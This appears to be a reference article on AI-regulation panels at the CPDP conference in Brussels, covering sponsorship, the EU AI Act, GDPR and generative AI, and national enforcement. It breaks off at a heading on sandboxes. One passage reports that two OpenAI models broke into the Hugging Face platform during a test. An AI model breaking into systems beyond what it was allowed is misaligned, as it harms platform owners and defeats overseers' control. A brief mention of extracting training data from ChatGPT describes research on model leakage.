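# AI regulation panels at the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP) conference in Brussels

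## The conference, its recordings and its regular speakers

Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP) is a yearly conference in Brussels on privacy, data protection and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Its main format is the panel, in which a moderator puts a question to three or four speakers, usually a mix of officials, academics, company staff and campaigners. Each panel lasts about 75 minutes, and the audience joins in towards the end. Some speakers helped to shape the EU's AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, and others have to enforce or obey it. The organisers film many of the panels and put them online, so anyone can check what speakers said about the Act while it was a draft, after it became law, and when the EU began amending it.

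Research groups at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), the Université de Namur and Tilburg University founded the conference in 2007. According to CPDP, the French computing institute INRIA and Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research joined later, and 20 academic centres now back it. Privacy Salon, a Belgian non-profit, organises the conference and manages its finances. In 2024 the conference moved from an arts venue in Schaerbeek to a former post office at the Tour & Taxis site and, according to its programme, began calling itself CPDP.ai.

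The new name followed a change in the programme, which tends to follow EU legislation. Dara Hallinan, a lawyer who worked on the programme from 2012, described the change in the 2026 conference magazine, *Shared Futures, Competing Visions*. Before the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, many panels debated what the text should say. Afterwards they debated what it meant. About four years after adoption, the focus shifted to a new set of EU bills and to AI, which Hallinan called the dominant technological theme of the last three or four years.

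The conference has also grown a great deal. For 2014 the organisers hoped for "more than 40 panels and workshops", according to a copy of CPDP's announcement. Ten years later, CPDP (2024) counted 89 panels, 42 workshops and 1,367 guests of 50 nationalities. CPDP (2025) listed 84 panels and "over 37" workshops for 2025, and CPDP (2026) listed 81 and 47 for 2026, so the number of panels has fallen slightly but the programme as a whole has hardly shrunk. Digital Watch's *Europe's digital crossroads* (2026), an outside account, put the 2026 total at about 150 "panels", which must include workshops and side events. It classed 33 of them as data protection, 26 as AI and 12 as the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's proposals to simplify EU digital law. By that count, data protection is still the biggest subject and AI is a large minority of the conference. Up to 11 sessions ran at once in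 2024, so each attendee could see only a fraction of the programme.

### How a panel gets onto the programme

Every autumn CPDP's organisers publish an open call for panels. The latest, for the 2027 edition, ran from 15 September to 30 November 2026 and invited proposals from research organisations, public bodies and civil society groups. Whoever proposes a panel picks the topic and most of the speakers. The programming committee asks for a spread of disciplines, countries and genders, and it can reject a panel or require changes before accepting it.

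Under CPDP's funding rules, proposers also pay a panel fee, which makes up for panellists' free entry. Speakers are unpaid, though the organisers may cover travel for doctoral students, campaigners and others who could not otherwise come. Hallinan described the job of fitting all this together as "diplomacy and balance". He hoped that his successor, Barbara Lazarotto, would plan more panels centrally, which he had not always had the resources to do.

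Most panels are therefore somebody's project, and it is useful to know who organised each one. CPDP (2025) listed panels by Microsoft, Google, many universities, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, the campaign network European Digital Rights, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions on data protection and AI.

The open call directs companies that want to run a panel to the sponsorship page, where CPDP charges €40,000 before tax for a panel on the main stage and €30,000 for a panel elsewhere. The higher price also includes five conference passes and a large exhibition booth. Under the funding rules, no single sponsor may cover more than 7.5% of the conference's costs, and private firms together may cover no more than 49%, but these rules don't limit the number of panels that companies may run.

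Paid panels are not necessarily sales pitches. Google chose the question for its 2025 session on privacy-enhancing technologies, but the panel had only one Google speaker, Sarah Holland, alongside officials from the OECD and the Commission's justice department. CPDP (2025) named a moderator from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

The sharpest published objection to CPDP's sponsorship came from Aral Balkan, a designer and digital-rights campaigner. He turned down a place on a plenary panel about surveillance capitalism, apparently at the January 2016 edition, after finding Palantir among the sponsors. Palantir sells data-analysis software to intelligence agencies and police forces. Google, Facebook and Microsoft were also sponsors. In *Why I'm not speaking at CPDP*, on his site ar.al, Balkan wrote that he was happy to debate these companies but objected to a privacy conference carrying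 their logos, because the public would conclude that people in the privacy field find the companies acceptable. He also disputed the idea that sponsors have no influence on the content, and pointed to sessions chaired by Microsoft and Facebook employees, including one based on research that Facebook had commissioned.

The evidence about the sessions is specific and sound as far as it goes. The evidence for Balkan's other charge, that CPDP would take anybody's money, is weaker because it rests on private emails from Paul De Hert, the conference's director, which Balkan characterised but did not quote. CPDP's published funding rules do let the organisers refuse a sponsor whose main activities conflict with the conference's aims. BloombergQuint's *Palantir Dropped by Berkeley Privacy Conference After Complaints* reports that the Privacy Law Scholars Conference in the United States dropped Palantir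 as a sponsor, even though it praised the company for not interfering with the content.

De Hert gave his fullest public answer much later, in a different dispute. For 2026, the organisers had set out to replace sponsor-run panels with a "Speaker Pool", a list of experts from sponsoring organisations whom other panel organisers could invite. Some people liked the idea, but others worried that it blurred the sponsors' role in the programme. De Hert replied in CPDP (2025), a statement of 23 December, that nobody had to pick from the pool. He added that CPDP had parted with sponsors in the past when "reference groups" raised concerns, though he named none. CPDP's packages for 2027 offer panels at the same two prices, so the sale of panels either survived the reform or resumed after it.

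None of this addresses Balkan's point about logos. The organisers have a better answer on content. Since 2016 they have published which sponsors run panels and which speakers have a sponsor's backing, so viewers can at least allow for a sponsor's influence.

### Films, reports and what they can prove

Three kinds of record survive from a CPDP session, and they are good for different things.

The programme gives each panel's title, organiser and announced line-up. It is the best evidence of who set the question, but it doesn't prove that a speaker turned up, since panels do change at the last minute.

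Films of the panels are the strongest record. In the 2026 conference magazine, the organisers promised to film panels and upload them to the archive and to YouTube if the speakers consented, and the 2024 programme included the same condition. A film establishes who spoke, what they said and what they were answering. It also preserves hesitation and irritation, which written summaries lose. However, the organisers promise recordings only "where available", and the missing ones are probably not a random sample, because a regulator with an open investigation or a company lawyer in the middle of a lawsuit has more reason than a professor to refuse to be filmed.

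Session reports fill some of those gaps. Volunteer rapporteurs attend a session and write a summary of a few pages. CPDP (2026) released that year's reports on 7 July and said they covered a selection of panels, workshops and events from the Culture Club, the conference's arts programme. That edition had 128 panels and workshops, and the magazine credits nine rapporteurs. The reports matter most for workshops, because the organisers' recap pages offer video of panels and Culture Club events but mention no workshop videos. For example, the first day's collection of reports covers a 2026 workshop on AI in law enforcement (CPDP, 2026).

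Each 2026 collection opens with a warning that the reports reflect the rapporteurs' own understanding and are not transcripts. For example, in the second day's collection, CPDP (2026), the rapporteur of a panel on consent first attributes one example, public authorities that rely on citizens' consent, to a single speaker, Paloma Krõõt Tupay of the University of Tartu. Three pages later, the rapporteur attributes the same example to "the panel". This happens because the form asks rapporteurs to answer the panel's set questions at the end, and they combine the speakers' views in their answers. A reader who saw only that last part would credit three other people with Tupay's point. A report is fair evidence that a speaker took roughly a certain position, but it is poor evidence for exact wording and proves almost nothing about what a speaker left out.

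Organisers sometimes publish their own accounts. CybeRights Center's policy note *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026) came out of a workshop held that year. Such a note can be more careful than a rapporteur's summary because its authors know the subject, but they also have a position to promote.

### Who comes back

Paul De Hert, a law professor at VUB and Tilburg who founded the conference, gave the welcome in 2024 and what the organisers called the "traditional opening" in 2025. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gave the closing remarks in 2025, which the organisers also described as a tradition, and the EDPS's *Agenda* lists him as closing the 2026 edition too. His office published the 2025 text on its website, so it is easy to quote accurately. No one on stage responds to the opening or closing speech, so each shows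 what its speaker wanted to say but not whether the claims would survive a challenge.

The other names need more care, because the same few people turn up in different capacities.

- Leonardo Cervera Navas, secretary-general of the EDPS's office, moderated that office's panel on AI sandboxes on 20 May 2026, which the programme lists as CPDP's *Sandboxing the AI Sandboxes*. He was running the discussion for the institution that had organised it.
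- Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon co-directs the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre at VUB. In 2026 she spoke at the opening night with the French MP Philippe Latombe and co-curated the track on young people online.
- Gloria González Fuster of VUB belonged to the 2026 scientific advisory board and helped to organise a pre-conference event on LGBTIQ+ rights. Those are organising roles, and they should not count as panel appearances.
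- Thiago Moraes presented a paper on how to define a regulatory sandbox in CPDP's *Academic Session II* (2026). A Thiago Guimaraes Moraes, presumably the same person, is among that year's nine rapporteurs.

Institutions return more reliably than individuals. The EDPS organised a panel on open-source AI in 2024, two on data protection and AI in 2025, and the sandbox panel in 2026. Microsoft, Utrecht University, the children's rights group 5Rights and a network of data protection experts around Europol, the EU's police agency, all ran panels in both 2024 and 2025. The host university, VUB, is also heavily involved. Its research group LSTS (2025), to which De Hert and González Fuster belong, announced "a strong presence" across all three days. The return of the same institutions partly explains any repetition of arguments from year to year.

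### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is modelled on EU law on machinery, toys and medical devices. A maker has to show that its product meets certain requirements before selling it, and public authorities check products on the market. How much the maker of an AI system has to show depends on what the system is for.

The strictest rules ban practices including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of face images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrowly defined cases.

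Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, the tier below the banned ones. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or if it serves a purpose on the Act's own list, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing, migration and the courts. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter disclosure duties. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces almost no new duties.

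The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. The *provider* develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, design for human oversight and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, usually without an outside examiner. The *deployer* uses the system. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its performance. Public bodies and some private ones must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, becomes a provider and takes on the provider's heavier duties.

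General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the Act because they did not fit well into a scheme based on purpose. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then also test and secure the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

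Several bodies share the supervision of AI. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities check AI systems. Each country decides which bodies act as its market surveillance authorities, but for policing, migration and justice it must choose either the data protection authority, which enforces the GDPR, or a body of comparable independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor checks AI systems used by the EU's own institutions.

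Each country must also have at least one regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies develop or test a system under a regulator's guidance. A company that follows the guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. The Act left the details to the Commission, and EDPS (2026) commented on the Commission's draft of common rules for setting up, running and supervising the sandboxes. Countries had until August 2026 to have one running, a deadline also given in the description of *In the Sandbox*, a session by the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

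The original timetable staggered the rest:

| Date | What was to start |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, and a duty to see that staff understand the AI they use |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; rules on authorities and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for the listed high-risk uses; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
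| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products; duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |

The Digital Omnibus later changed part of it.

The GDPR applies when somebody processes personal data, whatever the technology, and gives the people concerned rights they can exercise themselves: to see the data, correct it, object and complain. The AI Act also covers systems that process no personal data, but it gives individuals little beyond a right to complain and, for some high-risk decisions, a right to an explanation.

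The AI Act and the GDPR often apply at once, as when an employer buys software to rank job applicants. Under the AI Act, most of the obligations fall on the vendor, as the provider, before anyone applies. Under the GDPR, the employer is usually the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data, so it needs a legal basis and must answer the applicants. Two authorities may claim jurisdiction over the case. The AI Act's product-safety model also suits this software less well than it suits a lift. An engineer can test a lift's brakes before anyone rides in it, but whether a ranking tool discriminates depends partly on who applies and on what the employer does with the ranking.

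## Panels held while the AI Act was being written, up to May 2024

Before April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, a job applicant rejected because of a ranking tool had to rely mostly on the GDPR to challenge the decision. Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions, the person can usually ask for human review and contest the result. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that it largely did.

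CPDP took up AI early. The 2023 programme, *Ideas That Drive Our Digital World*, lists *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (2017) and *Data Protection and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) among the books that grew out of earlier editions. The titles show an interest in AI, but not what any speaker asked for. The GDPR's remedy for automated decisions has three weaknesses that are clear from the law itself. The applicant has to find out that software made the decision, a human signature may take the case outside Article 22, and the software's maker often owes the applicant nothing. The Commission's draft of the AI Act dealt with the maker, but gave individuals no right to complain or to receive an explanation. Negotiators added both rights later.

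### Arguing over the draft, 2022 and 2023

Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian MEP who wrote the industry committee's opinion on the Act, spoke at a session on content moderation, apparently in May 2022. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act makes progress*, she wanted lawmakers to focus on the content itself rather than regulate the whole sector at once. She also wanted the AI Act to be consistent with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In June 2023, Parliament instead put the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms on the high-risk list. The negotiators later removed them, an outcome roughly in line with what Maydell had wanted.

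The 2023 edition, from 24 to 26 May, fell between the committee vote on Parliament's version and the vote of the full Parliament, so there was still time to lobby for changes. Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache led the negotiations for Parliament. Kai Zenner, who worked on the text as an adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, appears in the programmes for both 2023 and 2024. The 2023 programme, printed before the conference, also lists several Commission officials, including Juha Heikkilä from DG Connect, the department that had drafted the Act.

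European Digital Rights organised the panel that criticised the draft most directly. It argued that authorities increasingly use AI to judge and control migrants in harmful ways, and asked how the Act could protect people whatever their migration status. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights moderated. The speakers were Niovi Vavoula of Queen Mary University of London, Anna Moscibroda of the Commission's justice department, and one representative each from Access Now and PICUM, a network that supports undocumented migrants. Moscibroda was the only official. Campaigners wanted outright bans on lie detectors at borders, automated profiling of individual travellers, and forecasts that help states stop people arriving.

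Campaigners did not get most of this. The final Act puts lie detectors, risk assessments of travellers and tools for examining asylum claims on the high-risk list, but bans none of them in migration. Authorities register these systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Campaigners did make one gain, on AI in the EU's existing border and police databases. The Commission's draft had largely exempted these systems, but the 2024 text requires them to comply by the end of 2030.

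Microsoft's panel was about general-purpose models, which the 2021 draft had not mentioned. The organisers argued that companies, academics and hobbyists now build models together and share them on sites such as GitHub, so a law that assumes a single developer might fit badly. This describes the industry fairly, but it also suits Microsoft, which owns GitHub and filled two of the five seats with its own moderator and GitHub's Peter Cihon. Christoph Schuhmann spoke for LAION, a German non-profit whose free image datasets other people use to train models. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties was the most likely sceptic.

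The final Act partly exempts open developers. A provider that publishes its model and weights under a free licence need not write most of the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The duties on training data and copyright still apply, so the provider must respect copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining. These opt-outs were also on the panel's list of topics.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, organised a panel on impact assessments, which it called "inconsistently defined and enforced". The panel was to discuss whether companies should assess their own systems or leave it to outsiders, and how much of the result they should publish. One speaker, Janneke Gerards of Utrecht University, had helped to write the Dutch government's model assessment for algorithms and fundamental rights. The Commission's draft of the AI Act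 did not require such an assessment. Parliament wanted one from nearly every deployer of a high-risk system, but the final text requires it only from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance. These deployers carry out the assessment themselves, which was EPIC's worry, and send the result to the market surveillance authority. As a rule, only public bodies have to publish anything, and a summary is enough.

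### The 2024 edition and the problem of training data

The Council, which represents the member states, gave the Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, and CPDP opened at six o'clock that evening. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, presented awards there. As CPDP announced, the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Alessandro Mantelero received one for calling for a fundamental rights impact assessment in the Act. European Digital Rights received another for its campaign against biometric mass surveillance, which had been less successful. Parliament had voted for a full ban on live facial recognition in public places, but the final text restored exceptions for the police. A third award went to Italy's data protection authority for investigating generative AI. In spring 2023 its order had led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from Italy for about a month.

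The next afternoon Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Université Grenoble Alpes, chaired a panel on what the GDPR and the AI Act require of companies that make such models. The panellists were Jessica Lee of OpenAI, William Malcolm of Google, Yann Padova of the American law firm Wilson Sonsini, and Félicien Vallet of the French data protection authority, the CNIL, where Padova had once been secretary-general. The organisers' page, *Regulating Generative AI*, also lists Clara Clark Nevola of the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as a special guest. No campaign group was on the panel, although noyb, an Austrian group that brings privacy cases, had filed a complaint about ChatGPT's mistakes three weeks earlier.

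The page links to the film and lists six issues for discussion, including web scraping, anonymisation, accuracy and whether a chatbot can avoid mentioning identifiable people at all. It does not attribute views to speakers. A later event description, Future of Privacy Forum's *Two (too?) Hard Questions for Data Protection and Generative AI* (2024), narrows the subject to whether anyone can lawfully scrape data for training and whether the finished models contain personal data.

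**Lawful basis.** A company that copies billions of web pages also copies names, forum posts and photographs, and the GDPR applies to personal data even when it is already public. The company therefore needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. It cannot realistically ask everyone on the web for consent, and it has no contract with most of them. That leaves "legitimate interests", which involves a three-part test:

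1. The company must have a real and lawful interest, such as building a chatbot.
2. It must need the personal data for that purpose, with no less intrusive way of getting there.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override its own.

The first part is easy, but the second depends on whether a model needs personal data. The German foundation Stiftung Datenschutz, which ran a panel on anonymisation that same morning, argued that AI often does not need it. If that is right, developers should remove names before training. But a model trained without names cannot answer questions about who wrote a novel or who governs France, and no filter catches every name in billions of pages.

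The third part depends largely on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who described an illness on a support forum in 2009 hardly expected the post to help train a commercial product. Health data also falls under Article 9 of the GDPR, which requires a separate exception, so legitimate interests alone are not enough. Orrick's *IAPP Europe Data Protection Congress 2024* (2024), the law firm's notes from another Brussels conference, records that many in the industry relied on legitimate interests anyway, while some panellists said enforcers generally mistrusted this basis.

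The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct errors. A language model produces likely sequences of words, and some of those are false statements about real people. noyb's complaint concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date.

The ICO had offered a possible defence in a consultation that April, saying that how accurate the output must be depends on what the tool is for. A program that suggests plots for short stories is allowed to invent things, but one that people use to look each other up is not. This distinction is sensible, but it helps less with a general-purpose chatbot, which people use for both. On 23 May, the day after the panel, a task force of the EU's data protection authorities concluded in a report on ChatGPT that warning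 users about errors is useful but does not by itself satisfy the accuracy principle.

**Rights over data in a model.** People can ask a company for a copy of their data, object to its use, and have it corrected or erased. In an ordinary database, the company can find the person's record and change it, but a model has no such record because training spreads what it learns across billions of numerical weights. The company can retrain the model without the person's data, which is expensive. It can also block certain outputs, which hides the information without removing it, or try "unlearning" techniques, which are approximate. Orrick reports that practitioners also complain that models are hard to "untrain".

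All this matters only if the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not, because it stores fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them. On this view, people have rights over the training data and the output, but not over the model. Researchers had already produced the best evidence against this view by getting ChatGPT to reproduce passages of its training data word for word, including real people's contact details.

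### How the authorities answered

The Irish authority, which supervises many of the big American technology companies in Europe, put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's data protection authorities agree on common positions. *Regulating Generative AI* quotes the Irish authority as wanting to bring "much needed clarity into this complex area". The EDPB adopted its answer, Opinion 28/2024, on 17 December 2024.

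It rejected Hamburg's general rule on whether models contain personal data and decided that authorities must look at each model separately. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody could extract people's data from it or that ordinary use would bring the data out in response to a prompt. The developer has to show this with documents, such as records of how it filtered the data and tested the model against extraction attacks. This standard is demanding for a large model trained on the open web.

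The industry did better on lawful basis. The EDPB accepted that legitimate interests can cover both training a model and using it, if the company passes the three-part test. Whether people could expect their data to be used this way depends, among other things, on whether the data was public, where they posted it and the site's settings. A company is more likely to pass if it leaves out risky sources, respects websites that refuse scraping, lets people opt out before training starts, or waits a while between collecting the data and using it. The EDPB did not promise that any combination of these measures would be enough.

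The third answer dealt with unlawfully trained models. If such a model still contains personal data and a company other than the developer deploys it, the deployer should make appropriate checks on how the developer obtained that data. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier breach does not affect that use. Authorities can impose fines and, in the worst case, order a developer to delete the model. A developer with a doubtful dataset therefore has a strong reason to make its model anonymous, and a sceptic could say that the EDPB left developers a way to benefit from data they obtained unlawfully.

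The opinion did not cover everything on the panel's list. It left out the special rules for sensitive data, a serious gap for anyone who has scraped data from across the web, and did not settle how accurate a chatbot must be. *GDPR Meets Generative AI*, a page about a later podcast interview with Christakis, concludes that the GDPR "need not be a barrier" if companies apply it properly. That seems right about the lawful basis, at least for careful companies, but optimistic about accuracy, since nobody has yet built a chatbot that never invents facts about people.

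### Whether the AI Act and the GDPR conflict

Two days after the Christakis panel, Franck Dumortier of VUB moderated a panel with a more pessimistic premise. In CPDP's description, *Latest Developments in AI and Data Protection*, the organisers called AI "essentially expansive" and data protection "restrictive", because AI relies on personal data and the GDPR limits its use. They thought conflict between the two was inevitable and asked how well the new Act could deal with it. The speakers were all legal scholars: Indra Spiecker gen. Döhmann of Cologne, Juliano Maranhão of the European University Institute, Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon of the Brussels Privacy Hub and Vagelis Papakonstantinou, whom the programme lists under his law firm. CDSL, the VUB research group that organised the panel, links to the video.

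"Inevitable" is too strong as a general claim. At the same edition, a panel from the Université de Namur started from the opposite idea, that companies and regulators could use AI to protect privacy, for instance by automating people's data rights. But the two laws are in tension in places. One is testing AI for unfairness, the subject of a panel Uber had organised in May 2023, with Zenner among the speakers. To find out whether a hiring tool rejects more disabled applicants, somebody has to know which applicants are disabled, and the GDPR generally forbids companies to process that information.

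The AI Act's drafters anticipated that checking for bias could require sensitive data. The Act lets the provider of a high-risk system use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data, such as synthetic records, would not suffice and that the provider deletes the sensitive data afterwards. As adopted in 2024, the exception covered only providers of high-risk systems, so an employer that wanted to use sensitive data to check a tool it had bought still had to find its own justification under the GDPR.

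On most other points the Act leaves the GDPR as it was. A provider can meet every requirement for a high-risk system even if it had no right to use the training data. A company can usually obey both laws, but it may have to satisfy two authorities that interpret the facts differently, so "uncertainty", the word in the panel's title, is more accurate than "conflict".

### Supervising algorithms at scale

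On the same morning as Dumortier's panel, the Dutch data protection authority ran one on how to supervise algorithms once everyone uses them. The authority gave three reasons why this was getting harder. Companies that make AI tools are too far from where people use them to see what goes wrong. Customers who rent software over the internet learn little about how it works. And regulators cannot keep up with the number of uses.

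The authority promised the results of what it called a first-of-its-kind national audit of algorithms, to be presented alongside the Dutch public register of government algorithms and the work of cross-border research networks. The printed line-up does not quite match the panel description, which lists planned contributions from the interior ministry and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. The listed speakers include Felix Reda of GitHub and Raziye Buse Cetin of AI Forensics, a group that investigates platforms. Michael Veale of University College London was to set out the problem, and Karin Bruinenberg represented the authority.

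The Act helps with part of this through its EU register of high-risk systems and its requirement that deployers monitor them. But a council that uses an ordinary chatbot to draft letters to residents will usually have nothing to register, and the Dutch authority was worried about such mass-market products.

Veale had also moderated a panel the previous afternoon on whether the Act's enforcement would work better than the GDPR's. The Open Universiteit, which organised it, thought that GDPR enforcement had "not fully" delivered, partly because multinationals could in effect choose their regulator by deciding where to base themselves. It saw many of the same features in the Act: national authorities, a European board and fines linked to turnover. Zenner was on this panel too, with Karolina Mojzesowicz of the Commission and Eva Lachnit of the Dutch authority. The drafters had learned something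 from the GDPR and put the Commission in charge of general-purpose models, so OpenAI cannot pick a friendlier country. High-risk systems, however, stayed with the national authorities, and governments had yet to name many of these.

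## The 2025 panels on how to apply the AI Act

When CPDP met from 21 to 23 May 2025, the Act's bans had applied for three months and governments had ten weeks left to name the authorities that would enforce the other rules. *CPDP conference debates AI though a privacy lens* (Linkomies, 2025) reports that Paul De Hert opened the conference by saying that Europe had become very confident in its ability to regulate and needed to reflect, now that the EU was talking about deregulation. Most of the AI sessions were more practical, with speakers asking who would enforce the Act and what companies would have to do.

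### Choosing the authorities

On 22 May the EDPS's office ran a panel on how the Act fits with the GDPR, and Leonardo Cervera Navas moderated it. CPDP's *Navigating the Interface Between the AI Act and GDPR* lists four speakers: Markus Wünschelbaum, an adviser to Hamburg's data protection commissioner; Marietje Schaake, a former MEP now at Stanford; Uljan Sharka, founder of the Italian AI company iGenius; and Ignasi Belda, head of Spain's new AI agency, AESIA.

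Wünschelbaum had studied the draft national laws. According to CPDP's session report, he said that no country had officially appointed an authority yet and that their plans differed widely. Germany had considered leaving out its data protection authorities because they were thought to hinder innovation. Wünschelbaum works for one of them, so he had an interest in the outcome, but his facts are easy to check.

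Most countries missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), counted eight of the 27 member states on the European Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision. The list probably understates progress, since it leaves out Finland, whose law took effect in January 2026.

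The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, published a fuller survey on 17 June 2026. Nine countries had named both a market surveillance authority and a "notifying authority", which approves the outside bodies that examine some high-risk systems. Another 12 had done part of the job or had a bill pending, and six had appointed nobody. Wünschelbaum's examples had turned out as follows by the end of July:

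| Country | Wünschelbaum in May 2025 | Outcome by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Data protection authority coordinates | Draft law: it shares coordination with the digital infrastructure inspectorate |
| Ireland | Other authorities | 15 existing bodies |
| Finland | Other authorities | Existing regulators, with the transport and communications agency as contact point |
| Italy | New, dedicated authority | Existing cybersecurity and digital agencies |
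| Spain | New, dedicated authority | AESIA, founded in 2023, but with a law still in draft in June |
| Poland | New, dedicated authority | A new commission, in a bill that had passed the lower house by June |
| Germany | One main authority | The Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates energy and telecoms networks |

He was right about the variety but wrong about Italy, which created no new body.

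Denmark is harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the nine because a law in force since August 2025 gives the lead to the Agency for Digital Government. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a newspaper report from a year later, states that Denmark had not named a national supervisor. The most likely explanation is that the 2025 law covered the bans and left the later rules to another law.

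Germany came close to what Wünschelbaum had feared. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced on 29 July that it had taken over as market surveillance authority, contact point and complaints office. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) leaves finance to the financial regulator and regulated products to their existing authorities, but gives no data protection authority a market surveillance role. The states choose who supervises their own public bodies, so some may still pick their data protection authorities.

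Germany set up a three-member chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in policing, migration and the courts, where the supervisor must be as independent as a data protection authority. Its members are the agency's president and vice-presidents. The law forbids them to take instructions, but because they also run the agency, the chamber looks less independent than a separate body would. The Bundesnetzagentur also needs the finance ministry's agreement to act against a federal tax office it suspects of breaking the Act. If they can't agree in time, the ministry takes over the case.

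Anu Talus, who chaired the EDPB, had argued the opposite on another panel that day, *Emerging Patterns in EU Digital Regulation*. She thought data protection authorities were suited to market surveillance because they were independent and understood people's rights, though they would need more resources and clearer rules on sharing confidential case files. But in the June 2026 survey, only Luxembourg planned to make its data protection authority the main supervisor, while Denmark and Malta gave theirs a smaller role.

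The Dutch data protection authority stands to gain a larger role than most. Under the plan in the Tweede Kamer's *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur* (2026), it would oversee the bans and many high-risk uses, including those in recruitment, education and policing. In March 2026 it was still waiting for a law and complained of a "lack of progress in the design of supervision", according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026).

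### What data regulators would have to learn

Wünschelbaum also explained why the new job would be unfamiliar to data protection authorities. They usually judge whether a company had a good enough reason to use personal data and took enough care with it, and they can rarely describe in advance what perfect compliance looks like. Under product law, by contrast, engineers write a technical standard, and authorities presume that a company that follows it complies with the law. Regulators would therefore have to get used to checking quality management and technical details, and to letting imperfect products onto the market.

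He expected "ISO norms" to set the target. The presumption of conformity comes from European standards that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal, so an ISO standard does not create it on its own.

Wünschelbaum also predicted that the meanings of "necessary" and "legitimate interest" in the GDPR would change. This is more doubtful, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR's tests in place, although regulators who work mainly on product standards may well become more relaxed about data.

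Schaake thought the GDPR had been "hyped beyond reasonable heights" and then poorly enforced, because authorities had too little money and did not start with the biggest cases. She believed that the AI Act's drafters had learned from this and paid more attention to resources and to hiring good people. She also criticised the EU's thinking behind the GDPR for considering only how to protect personal data, and not what large datasets could do, at a crucial moment for AI.

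Her optimism about resources looks premature. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission was about to gain its powers over general-purpose models. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

Later events have given more support to Schaake's worry that companies hold the information regulators need. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had negotiated the Act for Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and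 access to models, and to fine their providers.

Sharka thought there was no hurry. He said AI was "hardly even in use yet" and would not be pervasive for another 20 years, so Europe could let OpenAI and Google pay for the research and then release a better-finished product. He was already wrong about how many people use it. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and more than a billion people now use AI. His case was stronger for businesses, since 13.5% of EU companies used AI in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to official statistics. But that share grew by almost half in one year, and a regulator that planned for a 20-year wait would act far too late.

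He also warned that European companies hand their intellectual property to American ones when they use centralised models, because data in a model is like sugar in a cake. The comparison fits training data, but many business contracts forbid the provider to train on customers' data. Sharka sells companies AI systems of their own, so the argument also suits his business.

### Sandboxes and the fear of regulators

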